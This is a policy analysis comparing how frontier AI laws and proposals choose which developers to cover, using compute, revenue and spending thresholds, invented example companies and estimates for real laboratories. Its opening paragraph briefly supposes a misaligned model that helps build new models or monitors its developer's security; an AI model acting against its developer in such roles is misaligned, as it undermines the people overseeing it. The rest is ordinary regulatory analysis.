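A model can be dangerous without bringing in any revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes two cases in which the developer doesn't sell the model to anyone. In the first, a developer uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. In the second, a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intends, helps build new models or monitors the company's own security.

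California's law requires only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, by default every three months. A laboratory without a product has no such duty, even though it uses all its models internally. It also doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to outsiders. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and its employees would have whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines deployment in the same way, so it too would require its basic report only once the model was available to outsiders.

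Anyone can run a downloaded open-weight model without paying its developer, and cloud companies can charge for hosting it. A popular open-weight model might therefore have more users than a commercial rival while its developer reports almost no AI-derived revenue. A test based on whole-company revenue would still cover a developer with, for example, a large advertising business, but not a start-up.

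California's legislators acknowledged this limit of their test in one of the law's findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed then.

### What a spending test adds

A spending test can cover a laboratory before it sells anything. New York's RAISE Act originally used one, based on what a company had spent on compute for training frontier models. The Act later switched to California's revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as narrowing the group of large developers.

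Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will fund a laboratory that has nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September, and press reports in April 2025 described a further $2 billion. These funding figures don't show whether the company has spent $1 billion on AI development or trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. If it trained such a model and spent more than $1 billion on AI development in a single year while earning no revenue, Anthropic's framework would cover it, but California would not treat it as a large developer.

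Ball and Ramakrishnan make a broader case for looking at spending. Some of the worst failures they imagine have little to do with the size of any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A cutoff on a single model's compute may miss all of these, but a company working at the frontier has to spend a lot of money. They also expect the list of such companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, to change more slowly than the models do.

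LawAI, a legal research institute, preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures when it commented on the California working group's report in 2025. It wanted a threshold to be clear, measurable, verifiable and related to risk, and thought compute met those conditions best.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that compute is getting harder to measure. For example, they ask whether to count a training run twice if it fails and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A spending total avoids both questions because it includes the cost of failed runs and continued learning, but it requires deciding which costs are for AI and when to count them.

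A spending test also misses developers that don't need much money. A follower can copy others' expensive discoveries cheaply, and a laboratory may use a government supercomputer for free or get computing power from a cloud company in exchange for shares. It's unclear whether a developer that receives $800 million of computing power for shares has "spent" anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be enough once dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case.

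### Which costs count

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed definition of AI spending among these proposals. The U.S. House text counts amounts "paid or incurred" for the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI. These costs count whether the company expenses them immediately or spreads them over several years, in its accounts or on its tax return.

Anthropic's 2026 framework refers only to "AI research and development" and doesn't define the phrase. One possible reading follows the accounting standards for R&D. US standards generally count researchers' salaries, outside services and the testing of new designs, but not routine improvements to existing products. If a company buys equipment that it could later use for something else, only the yearly depreciation counts, and only for the time the equipment is used for R&D. International standards require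 companies to expense research immediately but record some development costs as an asset. Companies in different countries can therefore report different R&D expenses for the same costs. The FRONTIER Act's wording removes that difference.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample language for a law. Under it, a developer would qualify by spending more than $1 billion in a calendar year on work on models that are trained on broad data and meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level.

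The table applies these three approaches to a hypothetical company's costs in one year. The company buys its chips in January, expects them to last four years and uses them half the time for training and half for serving customers. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Cost | Amount paid | FRONTIER Act, July text | US accounting standards | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute for training | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
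| Purchased chips | 800 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Salaries of staff who develop models | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| A new recommendation system | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Safety evaluation before release | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,580 | 1,180 | 880 | 930 |

On this reading, the company meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test in one year, although the Act allows three. It falls short of $1 billion under the other two definitions. If Anthropic's phrase means R&D as US accountants understand it, the company would not meet that framework's spending test either.

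Chips make the biggest difference. The FRONTIER Act counts the purchase when the company pays for it or becomes liable to pay, and the amount drops out of the total three years later even if the chips are still running. Depreciation spreads the same cost over the chips' working life. The Act also doesn't specify how to divide chips between training and serving customers. The table divides them by running time, which is easy to record, but a company might prefer to classify chips by what it bought them for and later move them to training.

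Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), would have treated chips differently again. It suggested a threshold of around $1 billion a year in "R&D or capital expenditures". Capital expenditure includes the full price of the chips, whatever the company uses them for, as well as new warehouses or delivery vans. The wording doesn't make clear whether a company would have to add the two amounts together. The company in the table, with $880 million of R&D by accounting standards and $800 million of capital expenditure, would be covered only if it did. The accompanying *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* instead referred to "aggregate R&D expenditure" and gave no figure. Anthropic invited start-ups to suggest other thresholds.

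Recommendation systems count as AI under the FRONTIER Act because the bill borrows its definition from a 2020 law. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A social network that trained one frontier model could therefore reach $1 billion mostly through spending on its news feed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's focus on general-purpose models avoids this problem, but it depends partly on the developer's aims, which a company can describe in its own favour.

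Share awards can be a large part of pay at a start-up, but the bill doesn't say whether awards to researchers count as R&D spending. The phrase "paid or incurred" could include them, since accountants record a share award as a cost even though no cash leaves the company.

Counting safety evaluation toward a spending threshold can penalize developers for testing. A developer that has spent $980 million on AI in three years and then hires outside testers for $25 million would cross the FRONTIER Act's threshold because of the testing. Casper and colleagues leave safety work out of their compute totals to avoid this kind of penalty. For spending, the effect is small for most companies, and a general exemption would encourage them to relabel other work as safety. A law could exempt only payments to independent evaluators, which a regulator could check from invoices.

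### Calendar years and rolling windows

California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company's status is settled on 1 January and stays the same for twelve months. This gives companies certainty, but the test can be very slow to cover a company that grows as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end.

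A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. It isn't the revenue a company has booked. If Anthropic's run rate rose by a steady percentage each month during 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, its revenue for the year would have been about $3.6 billion. If it had risen the same way during 2024, from an assumed $100 million to $1 billion, revenue for that year would have been about $390 million.

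These estimates show when Anthropic would have met different tests had they existed then.

| Revenue test | Date on which Anthropic would first have met it |
|---|---|
| Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
| Over $500 million in the previous 12 months, checked monthly | 1 March 2025 |
| Over $5 billion in the previous 36 months, checked monthly | 1 March 2026 |

Under the calendar-year test, Anthropic would not have counted as a large developer at any point in 2025, because the test would still have used its much smaller 2024 sales. With a monthly check of the previous 12 months' sales, it would have qualified ten months earlier. The last row shows the revenue half of the FRONTIER Act's "very large" tier and assumes that sales in early 2026 stayed at or above their December level.

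A longer measurement period doesn't by itself delay coverage. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue or spending over 36 months, so a new company qualifies as soon as its total reaches the threshold, even if it has operated for less than 36 months. A laboratory that starts work in April 2027 and spends $200 million a month on AI would reach $1 billion at the end of August and meet the Act's spending test on 1 September. A test based on spending $1 billion in the previous calendar year would cover it from 1 January 2028. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses yearly amounts but doesn't specify which year.

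The longer window matters more when a company stops spending. A developer that spent $1.5 billion on one model in January 2027 and almost nothing afterwards would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test until January 2030, but a calendar-year test would cover it only in 2028. The longer period makes sense for a safety law because the model may still be in use long after the developer paid for it. New York's original test went further. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes it as applying to a company's total compute costs, which would never fall, even if the company stopped spending.

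Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid the delay by also covering a developer that plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. The laboratory in the example could then be covered before it spent anything. A regulator would need evidence of the plan, such as a board-approved budget or a contract for computing power. A company might budget $990 million and then spend more than $1 billion, so the test for past spending would still be necessary.

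### Affiliates

All of the US laws and bills with revenue tests described here add the figures of a developer's affiliates to its own. Otherwise, a large company could avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. In California, an affiliate is anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves out part of California's definition of an affiliate. It describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns its laboratory directly, because there is no company in between. A laboratory with $30 million of its own revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would fall below the Act's $50 million revenue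 threshold, even if its parent had sales of $50 billion. A court might reject this odd result, but restoring California's wording would remove the doubt.

The FRONTIER Act and California's law don't define control in their lists of definitions. A shareholder with 51 per cent usually has control, but whether one with 30 per cent does depends on its voting rights and board seats. Whether an investor has control can matter more than how much it invested. A laboratory with no sales counts as large in California if it belongs to a large technology company, but not if it received the same amount from three minority investors.

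Two companies can also be affiliates because the same individual controls both. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from an insurance publisher, New York's law counts an individual as a "person" and defines an affiliate as a person who controls or shares control with another. If the same founder controls a carmaker and an AI laboratory, New York would add the carmaker's revenue to the laboratory's.

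Adding up the spending of several companies can count the same money twice. Suppose a cloud company spends $500 million on chips and rents them to its sister laboratory for $600 million. The group has paid outsiders only $500 million, but the two companies' payments add up to $1.1 billion, which is above the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer. Consolidated accounts, which treat a group as one company, remove such internal payments. The bill says only that the regulator should count the companies "collectively", so requiring consolidated figures would help.

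The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify whether to count a buyer's revenue from before an acquisition. If a company with large revenue buys a small laboratory in June, the July check could include all of the buyer's revenue for the previous three years or only its revenue since the purchase. Counting the full period is simpler and gives a better picture of what the new group can afford.

### Inflation

A fixed dollar threshold slowly falls in real terms. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, $500 million in ten years' time will be worth about $372 million in today's money. To keep its value, the threshold would have to rise to about $672 million. A law can do this automatically by multiplying the original figure by the change in a price index:

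Threshold now = original threshold × (price index now ÷ price index in the base year)

A footnote in Anthropic's 2026 framework adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation without naming an index or a base year. The adjustment doesn't apply to the $1 billion spending threshold, and the framework doesn't explain why. California's law has no automatic adjustment. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the thresholds but would have to consider inflation, efficiency gains and changes in training costs.

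The AI industry is growing much faster than prices. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose ninefold in a year when consumer prices rose by a few per cent. Adjusting a threshold for inflation therefore mostly affects companies that stay close to it for a long time.

Indexing the spending threshold to general prices may move it in the wrong direction. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, $1 billion will buy about 27 times as much in ten years. A threshold that rises with consumer prices would let a developer buy even more before it was covered. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the spending test is meant to protect companies with small budgets, but if the test is meant to find companies that could build dangerous models, the threshold should stay the same or fall.

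### Checking private companies' figures

Companies listed on a US stock exchange publish audited accounts every year, so a regulator can look up their total revenue. The accounts are less useful for finding revenue from AI or spending on it, because companies need not report either separately. A privately held laboratory may publish no accounts.

The FRONTIER Act would rely at first on companies to identify themselves as large developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that these developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, which would keep a public list. A company that believed it was below the thresholds wouldn't register, so its absence from the list would show only that it believed this. California's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risks and a large developer's compliance with its safety framework, but doesn't mention revenue.

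A law could instead require every developer above the compute cutoff to file a short yearly statement of its revenue and AI spending. The chief financial officer would sign it and show how the figures follow from the company's accounts. To protect confidential information, the company could report a range, such as "over $2 billion", and give exact figures only if it was near a threshold. An outside accountant would need to examine only those few borderline companies.

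Regulators could check a company's largest costs against records held by others. Cloud companies have invoices for rented compute, and chip makers have sales records. Tax returns contain figures for revenue and payroll, but federal law limits when the tax authority can share them with other agencies, so the regulator might have to get copies from the company. None of these records shows how much of a mixed-use data centre's time went to training, so the regulator would also need the company's usage logs.

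Under the FRONTIER Act's monthly check, the figures would usually be unaudited, because auditors normally examine a company's accounts once a year. An auditor might find in April that a developer had spent $1 billion by the previous November. By then, the developer's 90 days for hiring a compliance auditor might have passed. The bill would need to specify whether the 90 days run from the date the company crossed the threshold or from the date it should have known it had.

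## Combining the tests and seeing who is covered

After defining compute, revenue and spending, lawmakers must decide how to combine the three tests. A law that applies only to developers that exceed every threshold usually covers fewer companies than one that applies to developers that exceed any of them, even if the thresholds are the same.

### How "and" and "or" change coverage

Five invented developers show the difference. Their annual figures stay the same for three years, and all their revenue comes from AI.

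| Developer | Training compute of its largest model | Annual revenue | Annual AI R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| B | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | $2 billion |
| C | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| D | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $150 million | $400 million |
| E | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $600 million | $700 million |

Four of them (A, B, D and E) have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and three (A, C and E) earn more than $500 million a year. A law for developers above both thresholds would cover only A and E, while a law for developers above either one would cover all five. The count follows a simple rule:

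Covered by "or" = above the compute cutoff + above the revenue threshold − above both

Here that is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5.

Adding a test with "and" can remove developers from coverage but never add them, so it reduces needless coverage but makes missed risks more likely. Adding a test with "or" has the opposite effects. The two may give similar results in practice, because the companies that train the largest models also tend to have the most money. The choice matters most for a company like B, which has a very large model and no sales.

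How the tests are grouped also matters. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers developers that meet the compute threshold and either the revenue or the spending threshold. If meeting the spending threshold alone were enough, the framework would cover C, whose largest model is well below 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic rules out that reading by listing two criteria, requiring developers to meet both, and putting the "or" inside the second.

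### The main designs as formulas

In the table, revenue and spending are annual unless the formula gives a period of 36 months.

| Design | Formula |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | compute > 10^25 |
| California SB 53, heavier duties | compute > 10^26 and revenue > $500 million |
| Anthropic's framework | compute > 10^25 and (AI-derived revenue > $500 million or AI R&D > $1 billion) |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: "large" | compute > 10^26 and 36-month revenue > $50 million and 36-month AI spending ≥ $1 billion |
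| FRONTIER Act, July text: "very large" | compute > 10^26 and 36-month revenue > $5 billion and 36-month AI spending ≥ $10 billion |
| R&D alone | AI R&D > $1 billion |

The last formula comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to look at the company and ignore the size of its models.

California's formula, which pairs a compute cutoff with a $500 million revenue threshold, has been the most popular in the United States. New York's law, Utah's failed HB 286 and the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act all used this combination.

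Applied to the five developers, the formulas give these results. For the FRONTIER Act, "yes" means that the developer would need outside review.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53, heavier duties | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, July text | R&D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as very large | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | No | No | Yes |
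| D | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| E | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

All five designs cover A, and they disagree about every other developer.

D and E have models of the same size, but Anthropic's framework covers only E because E has higher revenue. Both are big enough to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. D has $450 million in revenue and spends $1.2 billion on R&D over three years, so only the compute cutoff keeps it outside the Act. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, or roughly a third of D's yearly R&D budget. If D did a run just past the cutoff, it would need a yearly compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act but would still be too small for California's heavier duties or Anthropic's framework.

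### The developer with no revenue

B spends $6 billion over three years, six times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer. Its lack of revenue keeps it out of both upper tiers, so it would have only the basic disclosure duties and no outsider would have to check its practices. Its exemption would end once its revenue within 36 months exceeded $50 million, less than 1 per cent of its spending in that time.

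The bill's sponsors may not have intended this. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", and B spends heavily on AI development.

The revenue condition does not clearly protect anyone. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit even if it has no customers. The bill's adequacy assessments must also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so the condition is hard to defend on the ground that a company without customers exposes nobody to its models.

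Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. He would change the formula for very large developers to:

compute > 10^26 and (36-month revenue > $5 billion or 36-month AI spending ≥ $10 billion)

This would cover King's hypothetical venture but not B, whose $6 billion of spending is too low for the top tier. To cover B, Congress would have to make the same change to the tier for large developers.

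King's "or" would also cover companies he may not have in mind. The bill counts all of a company's revenue, so an oil company or a retailer with $5 billion in sales over three years would need the most demanding review once it trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, even if it spent little else on AI. Deleting the revenue condition from both tiers would be a neater fix. B would then count as a large developer, and the oil company would need outside review only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI.

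*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes roughly this approach. It covers a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. Of the five developers, A and B meet both conditions. The spending condition adds little in the year of a large training run, since one run of 10^26 FLOP may cost $100 million by itself. It matters later, because a developer that stops training is no longer covered after a year, even if people are still using its model.

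The AI Kill Switch Act ties coverage even more closely to sales because it counts only revenue from the AI system in question, so B would again not be covered. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, but the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released. A revenue test for each system can therefore miss an unreleased model even at a company with billions in sales.

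### Where real developers fall

Few developers publish all the numbers these formulas need, so the table uses each developer's largest training run with a usable public figure. Most of those runs date from 2024 or 2025. "Probably" marks an inference from incomplete figures. The table shows only whether each developer meets the numerical thresholds, not whether a US law could apply to a foreign company.

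| Developer | Training run used | EU AI Act | SB 53, heavier duties | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, outside review | R&D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably, as very large | Probably |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative estimate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, as very large | Probably |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 (estimate) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably, as very large | Yes |
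| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, above 10^25 (no closer estimate) | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably, as very large | Probably |
| Meta | Llama 3 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 (from published size) | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Mistral, France | Above 10^25 (estimate) | Yes | Unlikely | Unknown | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Huawei, China | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 (from published size) | Yes, narrowly | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
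| DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 (from published size) | Not on V3 | Not on V3 | Not on V3 | Not on V3 | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | Unknown | No | Unknown | No, unless interest counts as revenue | Unknown |

The first four companies resemble A. OpenAI reportedly had $4.3 billion in revenue and spent $6.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2025 alone, so it should easily pass the three-year tests for a very large developer. Its compute is less certain. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is below 10^26 FLOP, but OpenAI has trained other models since.

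A developer's legal filings can be better evidence than an outside estimate. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law in December 2025. Only large frontier developers must publish one, which suggests that Anthropic considers itself above the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so under the affiliate rules in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, xAI's revenue now includes SpaceX's sales of rocket launches and satellite internet.

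Meta has more than enough revenue to meet any of the formulas. Hendrix named it among the companies that the June draft would cover, but Llama 3 405B used less than half the compute that the draft required. Hendrix is right only if Meta has since trained a larger model, which is likely but cannot be confirmed from published figures.

Mistral falls between D and E. Press reports put its annualised revenue at about $400 million in early 2026, so it may since have passed the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's framework. It almost certainly has no model above 10^26 FLOP, because Mistral Large 4 would have needed an implausible amount of training data to exceed that.

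DeepSeek releases its models with open weights and has reported that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's widely quoted training budget of $6 million gives a similar result, since it would buy three million chip-hours at $2 each, enough for about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's later models may have used more. The company doesn't publish its R&D spending, so the table doesn't show whether it meets the test on R&D alone.

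Another Chinese open-weight developer, Z.ai, did publish accounts when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024 it had revenue of about $45 million and spent about $300 million on R&D, so it was below D on both measures. By October 2026 it had one of the strongest open-weight models for cyber tasks. Unless its R&D spending has more than tripled since 2024, Z.ai is an example of a company that is close to the frontier but falls far short of a $1 billion spending test.

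Safe Superintelligence is the real company most like B. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. If it has, whether it needs an outside audit under the FRONTIER Act could depend on whether the interest on the billions it raised counts as revenue, a term the July text doesn't define.

### The case for regulating the company

In their 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI law should cover companies based on their characteristics and spending, regardless of which models they have trained. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

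1. The chief purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to find out how dangerous the technology is. Coverage therefore can't depend on a model's dangerous abilities, because people still disagree about which abilities to fear and how to measure them. A law that covered only models with known dangers would also reward developers for not looking.
2. Training compute is becoming a poorer guide to ability. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and its successor o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those fields within months. Neither small model is likely to have used 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has found another technical property that works better.
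3. Compute is hard to define, and different states could define it differently. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a new model that stays below the cutoff. One state might count the new model because a covered model helped to design it, while another might not.
4. Many risks come from a company's conduct as a whole. A developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Either could be fairly safe alone, but the combination might not be.
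5. Few companies work at the frontier, they have to spend heavily, and they change less often than their models do. A high spending threshold finds these companies, leaves small firms alone and saves the time of regulators who have little technical expertise.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that coverage should depend on a feature of the company. Their example is the $1 billion spending test in the last formula above, but they don't defend that figure. They say policymakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

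They support the fourth premise by comparing medicines with banks. Once a drug is on the market, its manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous, so regulators approve each drug separately. A financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so many banking rules apply to the whole institution. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product because its developer keeps changing it, attackers keep finding ways to trick it, and its safety depends on whether the company monitors it and responds.

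The paper also rejects regulating the uses of frontier AI. Its example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required written risk assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Under one reading, a small business would have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

### How far the argument goes

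The premise about company conduct is convincing, but it supports company-wide duties more than a spending trigger. A law can cover any developer that has trained one very large model and then impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a hybrid and say it could be a sensible intermediate step. Congress can keep the compute cutoff and still have auditors examine a developer's security and staff vetting.

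The July FRONTIER Act is only partly such a hybrid. It covers companies, but the House text requires a developer's safety framework to apply to each "frontier model", meaning one above 10^26 FLOP. A company could therefore be covered because of one large model and leave its smaller models out of the framework. o1-mini would fall into this gap. Anthropic's framework avoids the gap by requiring a covered developer's risk reports to include every model it offers to outsiders, along with any substantially riskier model it uses internally.

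Company-wide duties also save regulators from defining a "new" model. The FRONTIER Act requires a report whenever a developer releases a model that is new or substantially modified, so somebody has to decide whether an update counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and between those dates if it makes a decision that greatly increases ability or risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

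That leaves the weakness of compute as the main reason to change the trigger itself. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy but would keep the 10^26 cutoff, have the regulator review it on a fixed schedule, and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if progress comes mainly from reinforcement learning and from computation when models are used, training compute will keep getting worse as a proxy however well the regulator updates the cutoff. They also doubt that a government short of technical staff would update it well.

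The paper's examples are a weaker objection to a company-wide cutoff, which misses a developer only if all of its models fall below the threshold. Developers of small, efficient models often have a large one too. OpenAI, for example, would hardly have escaped such a rule just because o1-mini is small.

The industry groups that opposed California's SB 53 made the opposite objection, that a law should follow the model's risk rather than its developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that no model is safe in itself, because its safety depends largely on the systems and procedures around it. This is persuasive for a chatbot that its developer runs and monitors, but less so for an open-weight model that anyone can download, because the developer's conduct after release can't make copies on other people's computers safer.

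A developer might divide its spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to spot this, as bank regulators do when one owner controls several firms, and think it would be obvious among so few developers. They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of these companies could help someone make a biological weapon, a separate company-based rule might cover them. If there were too many, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work. In that case, Ball and Ramakrishnan favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

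A company-based rule must also define which companies it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan modelled on the oversight of national banks. It would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate. That threshold would probably cover B, since investors who put billions into a laboratory usually value it at more than $1 billion. But the plan doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether it would include a bank that builds its own chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid most of this problem by counting only money spent on developing general-purpose models.

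### Testing the argument on B and C

A spending test covers B, but so does a compute cutoff with no revenue condition, because B's largest model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American cutoff. B's case therefore supports removing the revenue condition but gives little reason to remove the compute cutoff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's version might cover B sooner. It applies as soon as a company plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year, when it may still be hiring researchers and ordering chips. The compute test in the FRONTIER Act applies once a developer has started to train a frontier model. The difference is small for outside testers, since they can't evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet, but it matters more for security, because a thief could steal B's research before training begins.

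C is the most important test of the argument because a compute cutoff does not cover it. At the rental price used above, C's largest training run cost about $5.6 million, less than half a per cent of its yearly R&D spending, which leaves the other $1.49 billion unexplained.

C may have found ways to build very capable systems without large training runs. It might spend the money on thousands of experiments, expert-written data, and software that makes hundreds of small models work together. C would then be the kind of company Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about, and every formula with a compute cutoff would fail to cover it.

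C could instead be a large software company with hundreds of engineers who build ordinary assistants for accountants and call centres. Its models may be years behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would exclude a lot of narrow software, but it would probably include general-purpose assistants that C trained itself. Outside testers would then spend months testing models that pose no special danger.

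A regulator can't tell from the spending figure which of these two versions of C it is dealing with. The figure does give it a reason to ask C, and finding out might take a few meetings and some benchmark results. A spending test alone is therefore a reasonable trigger for a duty to report, but a weak one for compulsory outside testing. It also doesn't identify which of C's models the evaluator should examine.

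King's proposal would cover C more selectively. A model would qualify as a frontier model either by exceeding 10^26 FLOP or by scoring high enough on one of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. If C's models were highly capable, they could qualify through the benchmarks. C's three-year revenue of $6 billion and spending of $4.5 billion would then make it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, subject to a yearly compliance audit. If C built only ordinary assistants, it would not be covered. This approach relies on honest benchmark scores, and a company could have a reason to score badly.

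### Whether Anthropic's lower compute cutoff matters

A company that earns over $500 million from AI, or spends over $1 billion a year developing it, might be expected to have already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. If all such companies had, Anthropic's framework would cover the same developers whether its compute cutoff was 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The lower cutoff would add only companies that pass the revenue or spending test and whose largest model used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

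Of the five invented developers, only E fits that description. The framework would cover A and B with a cutoff of 10^26, and lowering the cutoff to 10^25 would add E. D's model is as large as E's, but D is too small a company to be covered. C easily passes the company-size test, but its largest model falls below even the lower cutoff.

Few developers would probably be added. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, names 12 developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have all passed 10^26 by now, seven are left, and some of those may have passed it too. Huawei is a likely addition because its total R&D spending is more than $20 billion a year, though it doesn't publish the share for AI. Mistral would be added if its AI revenue has passed $500 million. Saudi Aramco has a model just above 10^25 FLOP, but its oil revenue doesn't count in Anthropic's framework,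 so it would qualify only if it spent over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. If Meta has not passed 10^26, it would be the most important addition.

Companies that qualify through spending are less likely to remain between the two cutoffs than those that qualify through revenue. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 14 per cent of a $1 billion yearly budget, and that share falls as computation gets cheaper. E, which qualifies through revenue, would have to spend about a fifth of its R&D budget on such a run, and it may prefer to sell good products based on a smaller model.

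Gains in training efficiency are a better reason for the lower cutoff. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it falls by a factor of three each year, E's model could roughly match one that took 10^26 FLOP to train a year earlier, and so have the abilities that made last year's frontier models worth testing. Neither a 10^26 FLOP cutoff nor the FRONTIER Act would cover E's model.

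The size test keeps the cost of this extra protection low by exempting small developers. Anthropic's formula therefore leaves out D, which the EU's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP covers along with E. But D's model used as much compute as E's and could be just as dangerous, especially if D published its weights. Lowering the compute cutoff in Anthropic's formula would only bring in followers that have become large businesses.

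Anthropic has a commercial interest in this choice. Its models probably exceed both cutoffs, so the lower one adds duties for smaller competitors like E but none for Anthropic. That is a reason to check the company's reasoning carefully, but whether the efficiency argument is right doesn't depend on who makes it.

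## Limiting the burden of external testing

Outside testing requires a covered developer to spend money and staff time and to share some confidential information. Lawmakers can limit this burden by giving smaller companies lighter duties. They may have to, because few people are qualified to do the testing.

### What a developer has to provide

Under the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to give its compliance auditor access to its records, staff and systems. Engineers would have to answer the auditor's questions, and lawyers decide what to black out before the company published the report. The company would have to keep the full report for as long as it had a frontier model in use, plus five years. It would pay the auditor and a registration fee, which the Commerce Department must set high enough to cover the cost of the register. The bill doesn't specify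 whether a company near the bottom of the large-developer tier would pay less than one near the top.

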